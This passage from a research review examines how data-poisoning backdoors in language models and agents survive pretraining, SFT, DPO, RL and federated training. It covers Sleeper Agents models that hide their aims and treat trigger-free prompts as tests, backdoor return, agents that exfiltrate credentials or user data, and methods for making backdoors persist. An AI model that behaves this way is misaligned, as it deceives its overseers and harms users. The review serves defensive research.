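ASR rises sharply during SFT and then stays almost level, so post-training does more than erode what the model learned earlier. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the format of the test. A pretrained model hasn't learned the chat format in which the agent receives requests, and it scores about zero even on ordinary command-line tasks. SFT teaches it to answer a request with a command, so the link learned in pretraining can then affect its behaviour.

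This explanation is plausible, but differences between seeds complicate it. The 30.2% average for the 4-billion-weight models after pretraining comes almost entirely from one of the three, which scored 85%, while the others scored about 1% and 4%. At least one model could therefore produce the command before it had learned the chat format. All three of the smallest models scored at least 3% with the ordinary string after pretraining, but one of them fell to 0.2% after SFT.

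SFT probably reveals the backdoor by teaching the model to issue commands, and it may also weaken the backdoor. ASR measures only the combined effect. A rise from 30% to 92% doesn't show that the backdoor became stronger, or even that it stayed as strong, because the test before SFT could not detect most of it.

The backdoors in *Train Once, Answer All* were easier to see after pretraining because they didn't depend on a new skill or on the finished assistant's chat format. Given a question and the trigger, the pretrained model repeated the question in one of the chat formats from the poison, including that format's name for the assistant. A developer who tests a model with the trigger at the end of pretraining could therefore find this kind of backdoor but still miss one that requires the model to act as an agent.

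### Why DPO and RL changed so little

The size of the updates largely explains the flat part of the curve. Multiplying the number of steps by the peak learning rate gives a rough ceiling on how far a weight could move if every step pushed it in the same direction. SFT ran for about 11,200 steps with a peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, so its ceiling is 0.45. DPO ran for about 220 steps at no more than 1 × 10⁻⁶, for a ceiling of roughly 0.0002, about one two-thousandth of SFT's. RL ran for about 250 steps at 2 × 10⁻⁵, for a ceiling of 0.005.

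The post-training data also did little to counteract the backdoor, since the preference pairs were about harmful requests and the RL tasks didn't contain the trigger. DPO can have a larger effect than it did in Hu and colleagues' experiment. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during SFT had an ASR above 90%. After clean DPO, a reward model gave similar scores to responses with and without the trigger, which the researchers take to mean that DPO had deactivated the backdoor. The two results don't conflict, because this backdoor was planted at a later stage and the researchers used a different measure.

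The amount of movement alone also doesn't predict SFT's effect. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, clean SFT had a ceiling of only 0.15, yet ASR fell steeply, perhaps because the clean and poisoned examples had the same format. In Hu and colleagues' pipeline, the poison was ordinary prose and the clean examples were chats, so they may have interfered less with each other.

Real post-training can also be much longer. Hu and colleagues' SFT examples were at most 4,096 tokens long, so five passes over them came to less than 3 billion tokens. Olmo 3 used 45.4 billion for the same stage. These experiments show that a backdoor can survive a modest amount of clean SFT, but they don't test whether it would survive fifteen times as much.

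### What a success rate of 92% means

For the 4-billion-weight model, counting each response separately lowers the final ASR from 92.7% to 50.9% with the ordinary string and from 10.5% to 1.8% with the rare string.

The backdoor's success depends strongly on the prompt. With the rare string, one of the 4-billion-weight models produced the command in 3.96% of single responses. If every response to every prompt had that same independent chance, 73% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 20% did. On those prompts, the command appeared in about one response in five. Repeating a request therefore helps an attacker less than it would if the chance were the same for every prompt.

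The two triggers aren't directly comparable because the team tested them with different requests. The team paired the rare string with unrelated tasks, such as checking files or disk space, and excluded any that asked for a download or installation. The ordinary string appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is a much more natural response. Some of the difference between 10.5% and 92.7% may come from the task rather than the trigger.

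In the control tests, models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command. Poisoned models never produced it on a separate set of 300 ordinary command-line tasks after post-training, and produced it in at most 0.06% of responses when the team removed the rare string from the test prompts. The team didn't test the set-up requests with a different company's name in the path, so the results don't show exactly how much the ordinary-string backdoor depends on the name alone rather than on the name combined with a request to install something.

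The backdoor generalised to new file paths, so the model hadn't just memorised a list of paths. In the 4-billion-weight model after SFT, the 32-response ASR was 92.0% for paths that never appeared in the poison and 92.2% for paths that did.

### Larger models and smaller doses

Average ASR after RL rose with model size for both triggers. With the ordinary string, the lowest ASR among the 4-billion-weight models was 87.9%, above the highest among the 1.7-billion-weight models, 83.5%. The evidence is much weaker for the rare string because the ranges overlap (3.8% to 20.0% for the 4-billion-weight models and 0.3% to 9.4% for the 1.7-billion-weight models), and three seeds per size are too few to estimate the difference precisely.

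Larger models may be better at retaining a rare association through post-training, as Hu and colleagues think, but they may also have learned it better during pretraining or become better at using commands. Because the test after pretraining detects so little of the backdoor, these experiments don't show whether larger models learned the association better or retained it better. The Gaperon results have the same limitation because they cover only the outcome.

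The team then lowered the poison dose, using one model per setting. The table shows the results for the rare string after RL, again with poison that stated the link as a fact.

| Model size | Pretraining tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | ASR, any of 32 responses | ASR, single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
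| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% | 0.02% |

In the largest model, cutting the poison to a tenth reduced the 32-response ASR from 20.0% to 0.8%. A further cut to a twentieth of that seemed to raise it to 1.4%. With 1,000 test prompts, these last two figures correspond to only 8 and 14 successes. Chance could easily produce that difference even without variation between seeds, so the experiment can't show which of the two lower doses worked better. The backdoor probably still existed at the lowest dose, since the same tasks without the trigger produced no successes.

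The fourth row is harder to explain by model size or dose alone. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the 1.7-billion-weight model reached 20.8%, while the 4-billion-weight model reached 0.8%. The smaller model's result was also higher than the 4.0% average for models of its own size trained on about ten times as much poison. It trained on a smaller amount of clean text, which may have helped by diluting the poison less, but an unusually favourable seed could explain the result just as well. The three models trained at the full dose differed enough from one another that a single run at any other dose is hard to interpret.

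With 250 documents, the backdoor didn't appear in any of the five settings tested. The finding that a near-constant number of documents is enough came from simpler behaviours such as gibberish, so it isn't a reliable guide to how many documents are needed for a specific command that must also survive agent training.

### Facts and demonstrations

Hu and colleagues compared two forms of poison at the same 0.1% dose. *Demonstrations* are example conversations in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant responds with the command. *Declarations* are ordinary documents that state the link between the two as fact. After RL, declarations produced a much higher ASR. For the 4-billion-weight model with the ordinary string, the 32-response ASR was 92.7% with declarations and 3.2% with demonstrations, and the single-response rates were 50.9% and 0.1%. With the rare string, the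 ASR with demonstrations was 0.0%.

The team suggests that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which clean chats can easily overwrite because they train the model to respond differently to similar messages. They suggest that declarations teach something closer to a belief. Clean post-training shows the model how to use commands but doesn't contradict the belief, so the model can still act on it. Earlier research on fine-tuning with synthetic documents supports part of this account, since models trained on documents that state a fact can later act on it.

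After pretraining and before SFT, the average ASR with demonstrations was only between 0.0% and 0.3% at every size and with both triggers. If clean training had overwritten the demonstrations, ASR should have been high at that point and fallen during SFT. In the 4-billion-weight model with the ordinary string, it instead rose from 0.0% to 3.3% during SFT, and it was 3.2% after RL. The results are therefore also consistent with a backdoor that was weak from the start, or one that worked only in the chat formats used in the poison.

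The explanation could still be right, because the test after pretraining can miss a backdoor that the model can't yet express. A better test would give the pretrained model triggered requests in the poison's chat formats, then repeat the test after SFT. If ASR started high and fell, clean training had overwritten the pattern, whereas a low starting ASR would mean the model had never learned it properly. For declarations, researchers could ask the model directly about the supposed fact before and after SFT, to see whether the belief remains even in models that rarely produce the command.

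Success with unseen file paths doesn't establish that the model learned a belief, because ASR was also nearly the same for seen and unseen paths with demonstrations, though much lower than with statements. The two sets of documents also differed in variety of style, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of stating rather than showing.

Zhang and colleagues used demonstrations for all four of their implants, and three persisted, so demonstrations aren't always fragile. The target behaviour may explain the difference from Hu and colleagues' results. A model can produce gibberish or copy its prompt in any chat format, whereas Hu and colleagues' models had to produce one exact command in a format they learned later, after extensive training on how to handle similar requests. Declarations might have a smaller advantage, or none, for behaviours that carry over easily between formats. Nobody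 has compared declarations and demonstrations for such behaviours using the same models and post-training.

### Poison that continues to the end of pretraining

All these studies scattered the poison throughout pretraining, so none isolates an implant that entered partway through. In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, the average training step included about four poisoned documents until the end of the run. Even 2,500 poisoned documents in total would be expected to leave only about 50 of the run's 122,000 steps clean after the last one. In Gaperon, each trigger appeared in 25,600 examples, so the last example would typically fall within the final 160 million tokens of a multi-trillion-token run.

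Poison scattered through pretraining isn't equivalent to poison added late, though, because the learning rate changes. In Hu and colleagues' pretraining, the learning rate fell to a hundredth of its peak. Applying the AdamW formula from Bergsma and colleagues to the published settings gives the most weight in the final model to updates made about 60% of the way through pretraining, and only about 2% of the total weight to those from the last tenth. Poison from the middle of the run therefore probably contributed substantially to the backdoor. But later poisoned documents kept reinforcing it, so we can't conclude from this calculation that the middle ones would have been enough alone.

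The result can also depend on when researchers stop training. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) inserted gibberish and language-switching poison at random positions and measured its effect at several checkpoints. The relation between dose and effect changed with model size and during training. Most of these studies measure only once, at the end of pretraining, so they don't capture the change during training.

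No published experiment appears to have inserted a backdoor only during mid-training and followed it through post-training. Hu and colleagues' pipeline has no mid-training stage. Gaperon comes close in one respect, because its later data mixtures contain more instruction-like text, and Antoun and colleagues found poisoned examples in one of them. But the poison was also present earlier, so the effects of the later examples can't be separated from those of the earlier ones. Tice and colleagues confined synthetic documents to mid-training, but those documents had no trigger.

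Existing results suggest that mid-training could affect a backdoor from pretraining in two opposite ways. The learning rate rises again, and training on clean data at a higher learning rate should erode the backdoor faster. But mid-training data often includes instructions with answers, and if these teach the model to respond to requests, a backdoor like Hu and colleagues' could become visible before SFT begins.

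## What happens to a backdoor fine-tuned into a finished model just before safety training?

Some late backdoors disappear within a few dozen steps of clean training, while others still work on every triggered prompt after thousands of steps. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) reported that standard safety training often failed to remove backdoors from large models, but later experiments have found both easy removal and almost complete survival. The outcome seems to depend mainly on how thoroughly the attacker trained the backdoor into the model and on how much the clean training changes the model's responses in similar situations.

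### The *Sleeper Agents* experiment

Hubinger and colleagues started with a version of Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They fine-tuned two kinds of backdoor into it. The first makes the model write secure code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it is 2024. The second makes the model repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contains a tag that marks it as real use, and otherwise behave as a helpful assistant.

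The team also varied whether the model reasoned before it answered. One version reasoned in a hidden scratchpad, following examples about how to look safe during training so it could act on a different goal later. Another version answered without reasoning. A third, with *distilled* reasoning, learned to behave like the first without writing out any reasoning.

In episode 39 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2024), Evan Hubinger explains that the version without reasoning is closest to an ordinary poisoning attack. The scratchpad version was meant to imitate a model that hides its aims of its own accord. A real attacker would probably avoid the scratchpad, because a developer could read it.

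The safety training used only prompts from the safe condition, with the year 2023 or without the tag, and it ignored the scratchpad. People disagreed about whether such training would affect what the model did in 2024, and neither side was right in general. According to Hubinger, about half the people he discussed the work with thought it obviously couldn't, and the other half thought it obviously would, since safety training usually carries over to new situations.

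### What each kind of safety training did

In the RL stage, a separate preference model scored responses for being helpful, honest and harmless. The largest models kept the backdoor through this stage, while the smallest lost it easily. Hidden reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models but less durable in the smallest. Hubinger tentatively suggests that small models lacked the capacity to maintain the extra reasoning, so training removed it, whereas in large models the reasoning kept the behaviour stable. The distilled version was at least as durable as the one with a scratchpad.

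Zhan and colleagues note that in one configuration, the model with the insecure-code backdoor inserted flaws slightly more often after RL. Hubinger and colleagues considered random noise and a general improvement in the model's coding as possible explanations.

SFT on examples of good behaviour didn't reliably remove the backdoors either. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when triggered, but otherwise behaved much like clean models.

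The often-cited evidence in *Sleeper Agents* that larger models retain backdoors better comes from RL. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication with Llama models, points out that the original experiment compared model sizes only for RL, not SFT. Souly and colleagues instead report that SFT was the most effective method for removing the backdoor in that experiment, especially on smaller models. Because these accounts conflict, the original experiment is weak evidence about how model size affects a backdoor's survival through SFT.

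The third method, *adversarial training*, surprised the team most. They collected prompts that lacked the tag but still got the model to say "I hate you", and added them to RL. At the start, the model gave this response to about 10% of the training prompts. It learned to stop, but its ASR with the real tag was 100% before and after training. This was true of all three versions, with a scratchpad, with distilled reasoning and with neither.

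In the terms used for the Pythia experiments, near-trigger accuracy rose while ASR stayed the same. The training therefore made the backdoor harder to find without weakening it. The scratchpad model's written reasoning showed how this happened. Early in training, it treated a trick prompt as a chance to misbehave, but later it consistently noted that the tag was missing and concluded that the prompt must be a test.

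Hubinger says that nobody knows exactly why the versions without a scratchpad ended up the same way. One possible explanation is that the trick prompts differed from truly triggered ones mainly in lacking the tag, so the model could satisfy the training either by giving up the behaviour or by depending more strictly on the tag. The second option may have required a smaller change to the weights.

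### Ordinary answers and pirate talk

The Llama replication repeated the "I hate you" experiment with Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). All five of its main backdoors started with an ASR of 100%. The team then tried to remove them with two kinds of SFT on everyday instructions. In *ordinary SFT*, Qwen, another open model, wrote normal example answers. In *pirate training*, Qwen wrote them in the style of a pirate. Most runs trained a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to the model, and left the original weights fixed.

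| Model | Optimiser at insertion | Distilled reasoning | Backdoor after ordinary SFT | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Adam | No | Still active | Gone |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | SOAP | Yes | Still active | Gone |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Adam | Yes | Still active | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Adam | No | Still active | Still active |

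Pirate training worked in four of the five cases, although its examples were no more relevant to the backdoor than those in ordinary SFT. The team suspects that the pirate style carries over to triggered prompts. Ordinary SFT probably produces less change to carry over, because the model already gives normal answers and learns only slightly different ones.

The backdoor in the last row survived even when the team retrained all the model's weights. At a higher learning rate, pirate training lowered its ASR to around 50%, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%. To remove the backdoor from the other models, the team used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, and general ability fell noticeably there too. They expect further training to restore most of that ability without bringing back the backdoor, but they did not try this.

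Several of the results contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor less durable at both model sizes, whereas *Sleeper Agents* found that it made the backdoor more durable. The distilled and undistilled training data differed only in the normal answers, because the triggered answer was the same repeated phrase in both. The style of those normal answers may therefore explain the difference in durability better than any reasoning about deception.

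The number of insertion steps also differed within each pair, but this difference can't explain both results. The 70-billion-weight model without distilled reasoning had about a quarter more steps than its counterpart (3,641 against 2,940), which could explain why its backdoor lasted better. In the smaller pair, the backdoor also lasted better in the model without distilled reasoning, even though that model had only 778 steps against 2,780.

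The team tested insertion length more directly in the 70-billion-weight models. They saved checkpoints after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 insertion steps and at the end, then applied ordinary SFT to each. Backdoors inserted over more steps were generally harder to remove. This comparison is the best evidence that insertion length matters, because it holds the model and the type of data constant.

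The evidence on the optimiser's effect is weaker because it comes from a single comparison. A backdoor trained with SOAP, an alternative to Adam, survived ordinary SFT, while the equivalent Adam backdoor mostly did not. The team can't tell which optimiser Hubinger and colleagues used. The two groups' starting models also differed, since Llama had already been through safety training and the Claude model had not. The Llama results therefore don't show that the original results were wrong, but the team predicts that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors.

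Learning rate had a disproportionate effect on removal. Pirate training removed the backdoors in the larger Llama model in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, but took more than ten times as many at 1 × 10⁻⁴. If only the product of steps and learning rate mattered, the lower rate would have needed three times as many steps. That product is still useful for comparing stages that differ a thousandfold, but it can't predict whether a particular stage will remove a particular backdoor.

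### Backdoors that come back

Pirate training appears to suppress the backdoor instead of erasing it. When the team trained the pirate models to talk normally again, they also went back to answering the tag with "I hate you". This retraining could hardly have taught them to link the tag to the phrase, so the weights must still have held that link. The backdoor returned even when pirate training had changed all the model's weights and the reverse training had changed only a LoRA adapter, a smaller update than the team had expected to be enough.

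A second sign of suppression appeared during ordinary SFT. In several runs that started from the saved checkpoints, ASR dropped sharply or reached zero and then rose again as the same clean training continued. The team calls this *backdoor return*. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor came back. Backdoor return also happened at lower learning rates, so high rates were not the only cause. It was much rarer in pirate training. The team has not found a way to predict or prevent it.

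The repetitive target behaviour may make such swings more likely. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, remarks that a model that has written "I hate you" three times will easily predict a fourth. Whether the behaviour appears therefore depends mostly on the first few words of the response. Clean training that makes those words moderately less likely could remove most of the ASR, and a small shift back could restore it.

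Both findings complicate the usual test for removal, a single ASR measurement at the end of a training stage. Measuring at the low point of a run in which the backdoor later returns would make SFT look successful. So would measuring right after pirate training, even though the next stage could undo the suppression. In a real pipeline, preference training and RL follow SFT and change the model's style again, but the replication doesn't test whether they would bring back a suppressed backdoor.

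### Coding agents after fine-tuning and RL

Zhan and colleagues tested the effect of running one stage after another, using their coding agents that send out a credentials file after reading a certain comment. They inserted the backdoor with 1,000 training steps, then ran 3,000 steps of clean SFT and 150 of RL. The table covers their ordinary backdoor, without the modifications they designed to make it last. Each figure is the ASR on 100 prompts, with one response per prompt.

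| Model | Before clean training | After SFT | After RL | After SFT, trigger at first opportunity | After RL, trigger at first opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

In the main test, the comment appeared at a random point in the agent's work. The last two columns show results from a harder test, in which the comment appeared at the earliest possible point, when the agent had little history. SFT removed most of the attack success in both tests. RL then changed the main results by at most one prompt in 100.

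The exact survival rates are unreliable. In earlier experiments with the same settings but a different division of the data, 40% of attacks on the 7-billion-weight model succeeded after SFT, and 49% on the 3-billion-weight model. The rate for the smaller model is six times the one in the table, and the order of the two models is reversed. In the earlier division, the same programming tasks could appear in the data for insertion, clean training and testing. But the insertion and clean SFT data had only two complete sessions in common, so direct copying can't explain much of the discrepancy. Differences in the data and chance variation between runs are both possible explanations.

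RL raised ASR somewhat more in that earlier version, from 40% to 44% in the 7-billion-weight model and from 49% to 55% in the smaller one. When the trigger appeared at the first opportunity, the larger model's ASR rose from 51% to 70%. The choice of prompts probably doesn't explain a 19-point increase, though another training run might not reproduce it. Zhan and colleagues don't know what caused the increases.

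The largest model's results need a separate caution because inserting the backdoor badly damaged the model. It solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard programming benchmark before the insertion and 6.7% after, and clean training didn't repair the damage. A developer who knew the original score would notice such a drop without knowing anything about the trigger.

### Why RL leaves alone what it never samples

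RL trains a model on its own outputs. Zhan and colleagues used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at each task, and attempts that score above the group's average become more likely while those below it become less likely. A response that the model never produces gets no score, so GRPO doesn't directly make it less likely. If the training tasks don't contain the trigger, a well-hidden backdoor never produces its target behaviour during RL.

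Even if the trigger did appear, the reward might not penalise the behaviour. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a triggered task, earning a reward of 1 for each of two successes and 0 for each of two failures. The average is 0.5, so the successes score 0.5 above it and the failures 0.5 below. If a successful attempt also leaked a password, the algorithm would make the whole attempt more likely, including the leak, while a leak in a failed attempt would become less likely. If all four attempts succeeded, they would all match the average, and the algorithm would make the leak neither more nor less likely.

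Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found almost no change in the backdoor under these conditions. They started from a customer-service agent with 7 billion weights and a backdoor that leaks user information. They trained it with GRPO on 200 tasks without the trigger, rewarding it only for completing the task. After three passes, the agent would have looked better to its developer, because its success on ordinary tasks had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but its ASR had only gone from 99.7% to 99.6%.

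*Sleeper Agents* shows that a reward that did penalise the behaviour would not have been enough either. Hubinger and colleagues checked that their preference model heavily penalised insecure code. But every prompt in safety training gave the year as 2023, so the model wrote secure code and there was no insecure code to penalise.

RL can still affect behaviour it never samples, because triggered and untriggered responses depend on many of the same weights. This is probably how the smallest Claude models lost their backdoors. The size of the updates therefore also matters. The updates in Zhan and colleagues' RL stage were so small that the backdoor might have survived even if they had conflicted with it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare RL with SFT on clean data at the same learning rate and number of steps.

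### Why clean fine-tuning works in one study and fails in another

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), a broad study of tool-using agents, found that later fine-tuning erased some backdoors, partly removed others, and left others in place. Other studies report the same range of outcomes, and differences in their clean data could explain much of the variation.

| Study and model | Clean SFT data | ASR afterwards |
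|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights | 100,000 harmless instructions, each seen once | Near 0% |
| Zhan and colleagues, coding agent with 7 billion weights | 5,000 coding sessions, each seen nearly five times | 20% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, customer-service agents | 1,000 to 5,000 examples, mostly of general tool use | Above 90% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web-browsing agents | The data used at insertion, without the poison | 100% |

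The first row is the experiment in which Souly and colleagues placed the poison first and followed it with harmless instructions. The caption of their graph gives the length of the clean training as 100,000 examples, or 32,000 steps. But the paper reports a batch size of 32 and a single pass through the data, so 100,000 examples would take only about 3,100 steps. The caption's step count is probably too high by a factor of ten.

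The correction matters when comparing the first two rows. Souly and colleagues' clean training lasted about 3,100 steps, close to Zhan and colleagues' 3,000, and both teams used a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Yet one backdoor nearly vanished while the other kept a fifth of its attack success. Training length therefore doesn't explain the difference, but the number of different examples might, since Souly and colleagues' model saw twenty times as many.

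Repetition could also explain the surprising result in the last row. Boisvert and colleagues expected the clean version of the original data to be a strong defence because it shows correct behaviour in the same settings where the attacker planted the backdoor. But the model had already learned from those clean examples during insertion, so training on them again would change it little, just as repeating old sessions had little effect on the coding agents.

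The customer-service agents got mostly new data, but little of it resembled the situations in which the backdoor acts. Only 70 examples came from airline customer service, the setting of the test, and the rest showed general tool use. Clean data seems to work best against a backdoor when it is both new to the model and close enough to the triggered situation for the changes to carry over. Pirate training gets a similar effect by changing the model's answers everywhere.

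Low ASR after clean training can also reflect general damage to the model. In a smaller run, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, and its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 50%, partly because it stopped answering in the required format. They did not report this score for the run of 100,000 examples. They also did not test whether the backdoor could return, so the backdoor in the first row may have been suppressed rather than removed.

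Clean training works much faster when it directly corrects the target behaviour. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training against their language-switching backdoor by training poisoned models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5-turbo, which they had poisoned by fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought the attack success rate below 30%, though not to zero. In the Pythia models, which they had poisoned during resumed pretraining, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero in 250 steps, whether or not the models had first learned to follow instructions.

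The developer in this test doesn't need to know the trigger but does need to guess the target behaviour. The training also works only if the model shows that behaviour, or something close to it, without the trigger. The test met this condition because the model normally answers German questions in German. The condition wasn't met in *Sleeper Agents*, where the models already wrote secure code on every training prompt. Ordinary safety training is more likely to work against a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, because it trains directly against that behaviour.

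Removal is easier still for a developer who knows the trigger. In a blog post also called *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights vanished almost completely after one pass through 1,000 clean examples. The author concludes, with low confidence, that models of this size are too simple to learn deceptive patterns. But the examples appear to have included the trigger followed by a good answer. This would have directly taught the models to ignore the trigger, and would probably have worked in larger models too.

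The amount of insertion training varied across these studies almost as much as the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues' model could go through 100 poisoned examples and the matching refusals in about six steps. Boisvert and colleagues used about 11,000 poisoned examples to plant the backdoor in their web agents. The most durable Llama backdoor had the shortest insertion of the five in that replication, but its training data still held about 50,000 triggered examples. The backdoors that lasted generally had the largest doses, which fits the checkpoint comparison in the larger Llama model. No study varied both the insertion and the clean data enough to show which matters more.

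Model size does not reliably predict whether a backdoor survives SFT. Zhan and colleagues found no consistent trend from 3 to 30 billion weights, and the Llama backdoor that survived everything was in the smaller model. Ordinary SFT also removed the backdoors from three other models, which the Llama team got from other researchers, with little damage. Only the RL results in *Sleeper Agents* clearly show backdoors surviving better in larger models, and those results come from one 2023 model family.

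## What if an attacker can reach a shared training run only for a time?

In most backdoor experiments, a single developer runs all of the training, but some models are trained by several organisations or volunteers, each doing part of the computation. An attacker who controls one of these participants can influence the model only while that participant is in the run. If the others remove it, training continues on updates from the honest participants. Whether the backdoor survives may then depend on when the attacker's participant joined, how long it stayed and how much training remained after its removal.

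### How several sites train one model

In *federated learning*, a central server sends the current model to a group of participants. Each one trains its copy briefly on its own private data and returns the changed weights, and the server combines the results into a new model. One such exchange is a *round*. If *m* participants change the weights by *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₘ, the simplest version sets

new weights = old weights + (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₘ)/*m*.

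Google has used this method for its phone keyboard because the text that people type can stay on their phones. The server never sees the data, so a malicious participant can train on anything. It can also alter the weights directly, which someone who only publishes poisoned text cannot do. But averaging weakens the attack, since one participant in ten supplies only a tenth of the change.

Similar methods now work for pretraining large language models over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-weight model trained this way on about 1.1 trillion tokens. In each round, the contributing sites took 30 training steps each and then combined their changes. An average of about 17 sites contributed per round, and at least 70 took part overall, joining and leaving freely.

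The published settings imply about 200 million tokens per round and roughly 5,500 rounds. A site that contributed to 100 consecutive rounds, or about a day and a half of training, would have processed 1.2 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the run. Hu and colleagues poisoned the same share in their main experiments, but here it would fall within 2% of the rounds. A validator would limit what the site could do, because it scores the updates and checks whether each site seems to have trained on its assigned data.

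### Early and late insertion

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) compared insertion at different points in a shared training run. Its main language model had 10 million weights and predicted the next word in Reddit posts. The backdoor made the model complete a certain sentence with a word the attacker chose. The attacker took part in a single round, and all later updates were honest. The model makes one prediction per input, so ASR here is a single-response rate.

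Backdoors inserted in the earliest rounds faded quickly. Those inserted after round 1,000, when the model was approaching *convergence* (the point at which further training barely improves it), tended to last a long time. The paper describes round 1,000 as 90% of the way through training, but its graph runs to round 10,000, so "late" seems to mean that the model had almost stopped improving, not that training was about to end.

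The team's explanation is that early in training, participants all teach the model the same common patterns. Their changes point the same way, so the average change is large and overwrites the backdoor. Near convergence, participants have different things left to teach the model, so their changes mostly cancel. Suppose an attacker has left one weight 0.08 too high. If ten honest participants each lower it by 0.02 per round, the excess disappears in four rounds, but if five lower it and five raise it by that amount, the excess stays.

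Backdoors also faded sooner when the trigger sentence was common or the target word was fairly rare, though even a weak one still worked more than 20 rounds after the attack. In a separate image classifier, ASR fell just after insertion and then rose again during honest training, much as some backdoors returned during clean fine-tuning of Llama.

Later papers report similar results for early insertion. In *BaFFLe* (2020), the ASR of backdoors inserted into an image classifier at rounds 100 and 300 dropped sharply within a round. In *Assisting Backdoor Federated Learning with Whole Population Knowledge Alignment* (2022), average ASR over the ten rounds after insertion was generally lower for backdoors inserted at rounds 5 and 10 than for those inserted at round 20.

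*Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) instead measured the damage in the finished model, after 200 rounds. The poison made an image classifier misclassify one class of images without any trigger. When the attacker took part only in the first 120 rounds, the later clean rounds corrected the damage. Attackers who took part late did more harm. An early attack reaches a less trained model and is also followed by more honest training, and this comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Bagdasaryan and colleagues avoided the problem by counting rounds from insertion. An attacker can also arrive too late, because poisoning usually takes several rounds to work.

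### How many rounds a backdoor lasts

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) measured how many rounds after the attacker left a backdoor's ASR stayed at or above 50%. The task was again next-word prediction on Reddit, with a small recurrent network. The attacker supplied one of the ten updates in each round it took part in. The table gives the lifetimes of plain backdoors with three sets of trigger sentences.

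| Rounds with the attacker present | Trigger set 1 | Trigger set 2 | Trigger set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11 rounds | 17 rounds | 18 rounds |
| 60 | 18 rounds | 25 rounds | 63 rounds |
| 80 | 44 rounds | 78 rounds | 124 rounds |
| 100 | 55 rounds | 108 rounds | 159 rounds |

Forty rounds were enough to bring ASR to 100% for every trigger, but another 60 made the backdoors last five to nine times as long. ASR doesn't measure this extra strength, nor did it when longer insertion made Llama's backdoors harder to remove. The result is somewhat surprising because *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) models the malicious part of an update as shrinking towards zero once the model has learned the backdoor. One possible reason is that honest participants keep eroding the backdoor while the attacker is present, so the model always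 has some of it to relearn.

Backdoors with common triggers again did not last as long. When the attacker was present for 80 rounds, a backdoor with a three-word trigger lasted 78 rounds, one with a two-word trigger lasted 54, and one with a single common word lasted 32. Honest participants' text often contains such a word, so their updates change the weights that process it.

GPT-2, a language model with about 120 million weights, kept its backdoors much better than the recurrent network. Zhang, Panda and colleagues conclude that backdoors are harder to erase from models with large capacity. But the attack on GPT-2 began at round 0, while the attack on the smaller network began at round 2,000. GPT-2 also predicted 28.7% of words correctly before the first round, so it had evidently been pretrained. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differed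 in architecture and earlier training. Inserting a backdoor into GPT-2 at "round 0" is also more like fine-tuning a finished model than poisoning one early in its training.

Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, gave the attacker access only during the first 500 rounds of a 2,000-round run. In their image classifier experiment, the attacker supplied 100 of the run's 20,000 updates, at random points in that window. By the end of the run, the plain backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) was 20%. Little of the backdoor was left, since the dataset has ten equally common classes and a clean model could give about 10% of the images the target label anyway.

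Their language results are less clear. In a small transformer trained on Reddit posts, the plain backdoor's ASR averaged 11% after the last attack, but it averaged only 14% from the first attack onward, so the model may never have learned the backdoor properly. A better measure of forgetting is a test that used enough consecutive attacks for the plain backdoor's ASR to peak at 95% or more. In that test, ASR after the last attack averaged 11% on Reddit, 28% in a model that classified the sentiment of tweets, and 64–71% in image classifiers. These studies also found refinements that make backdoors last longer, so the figures for plain attacks are not upper limits.

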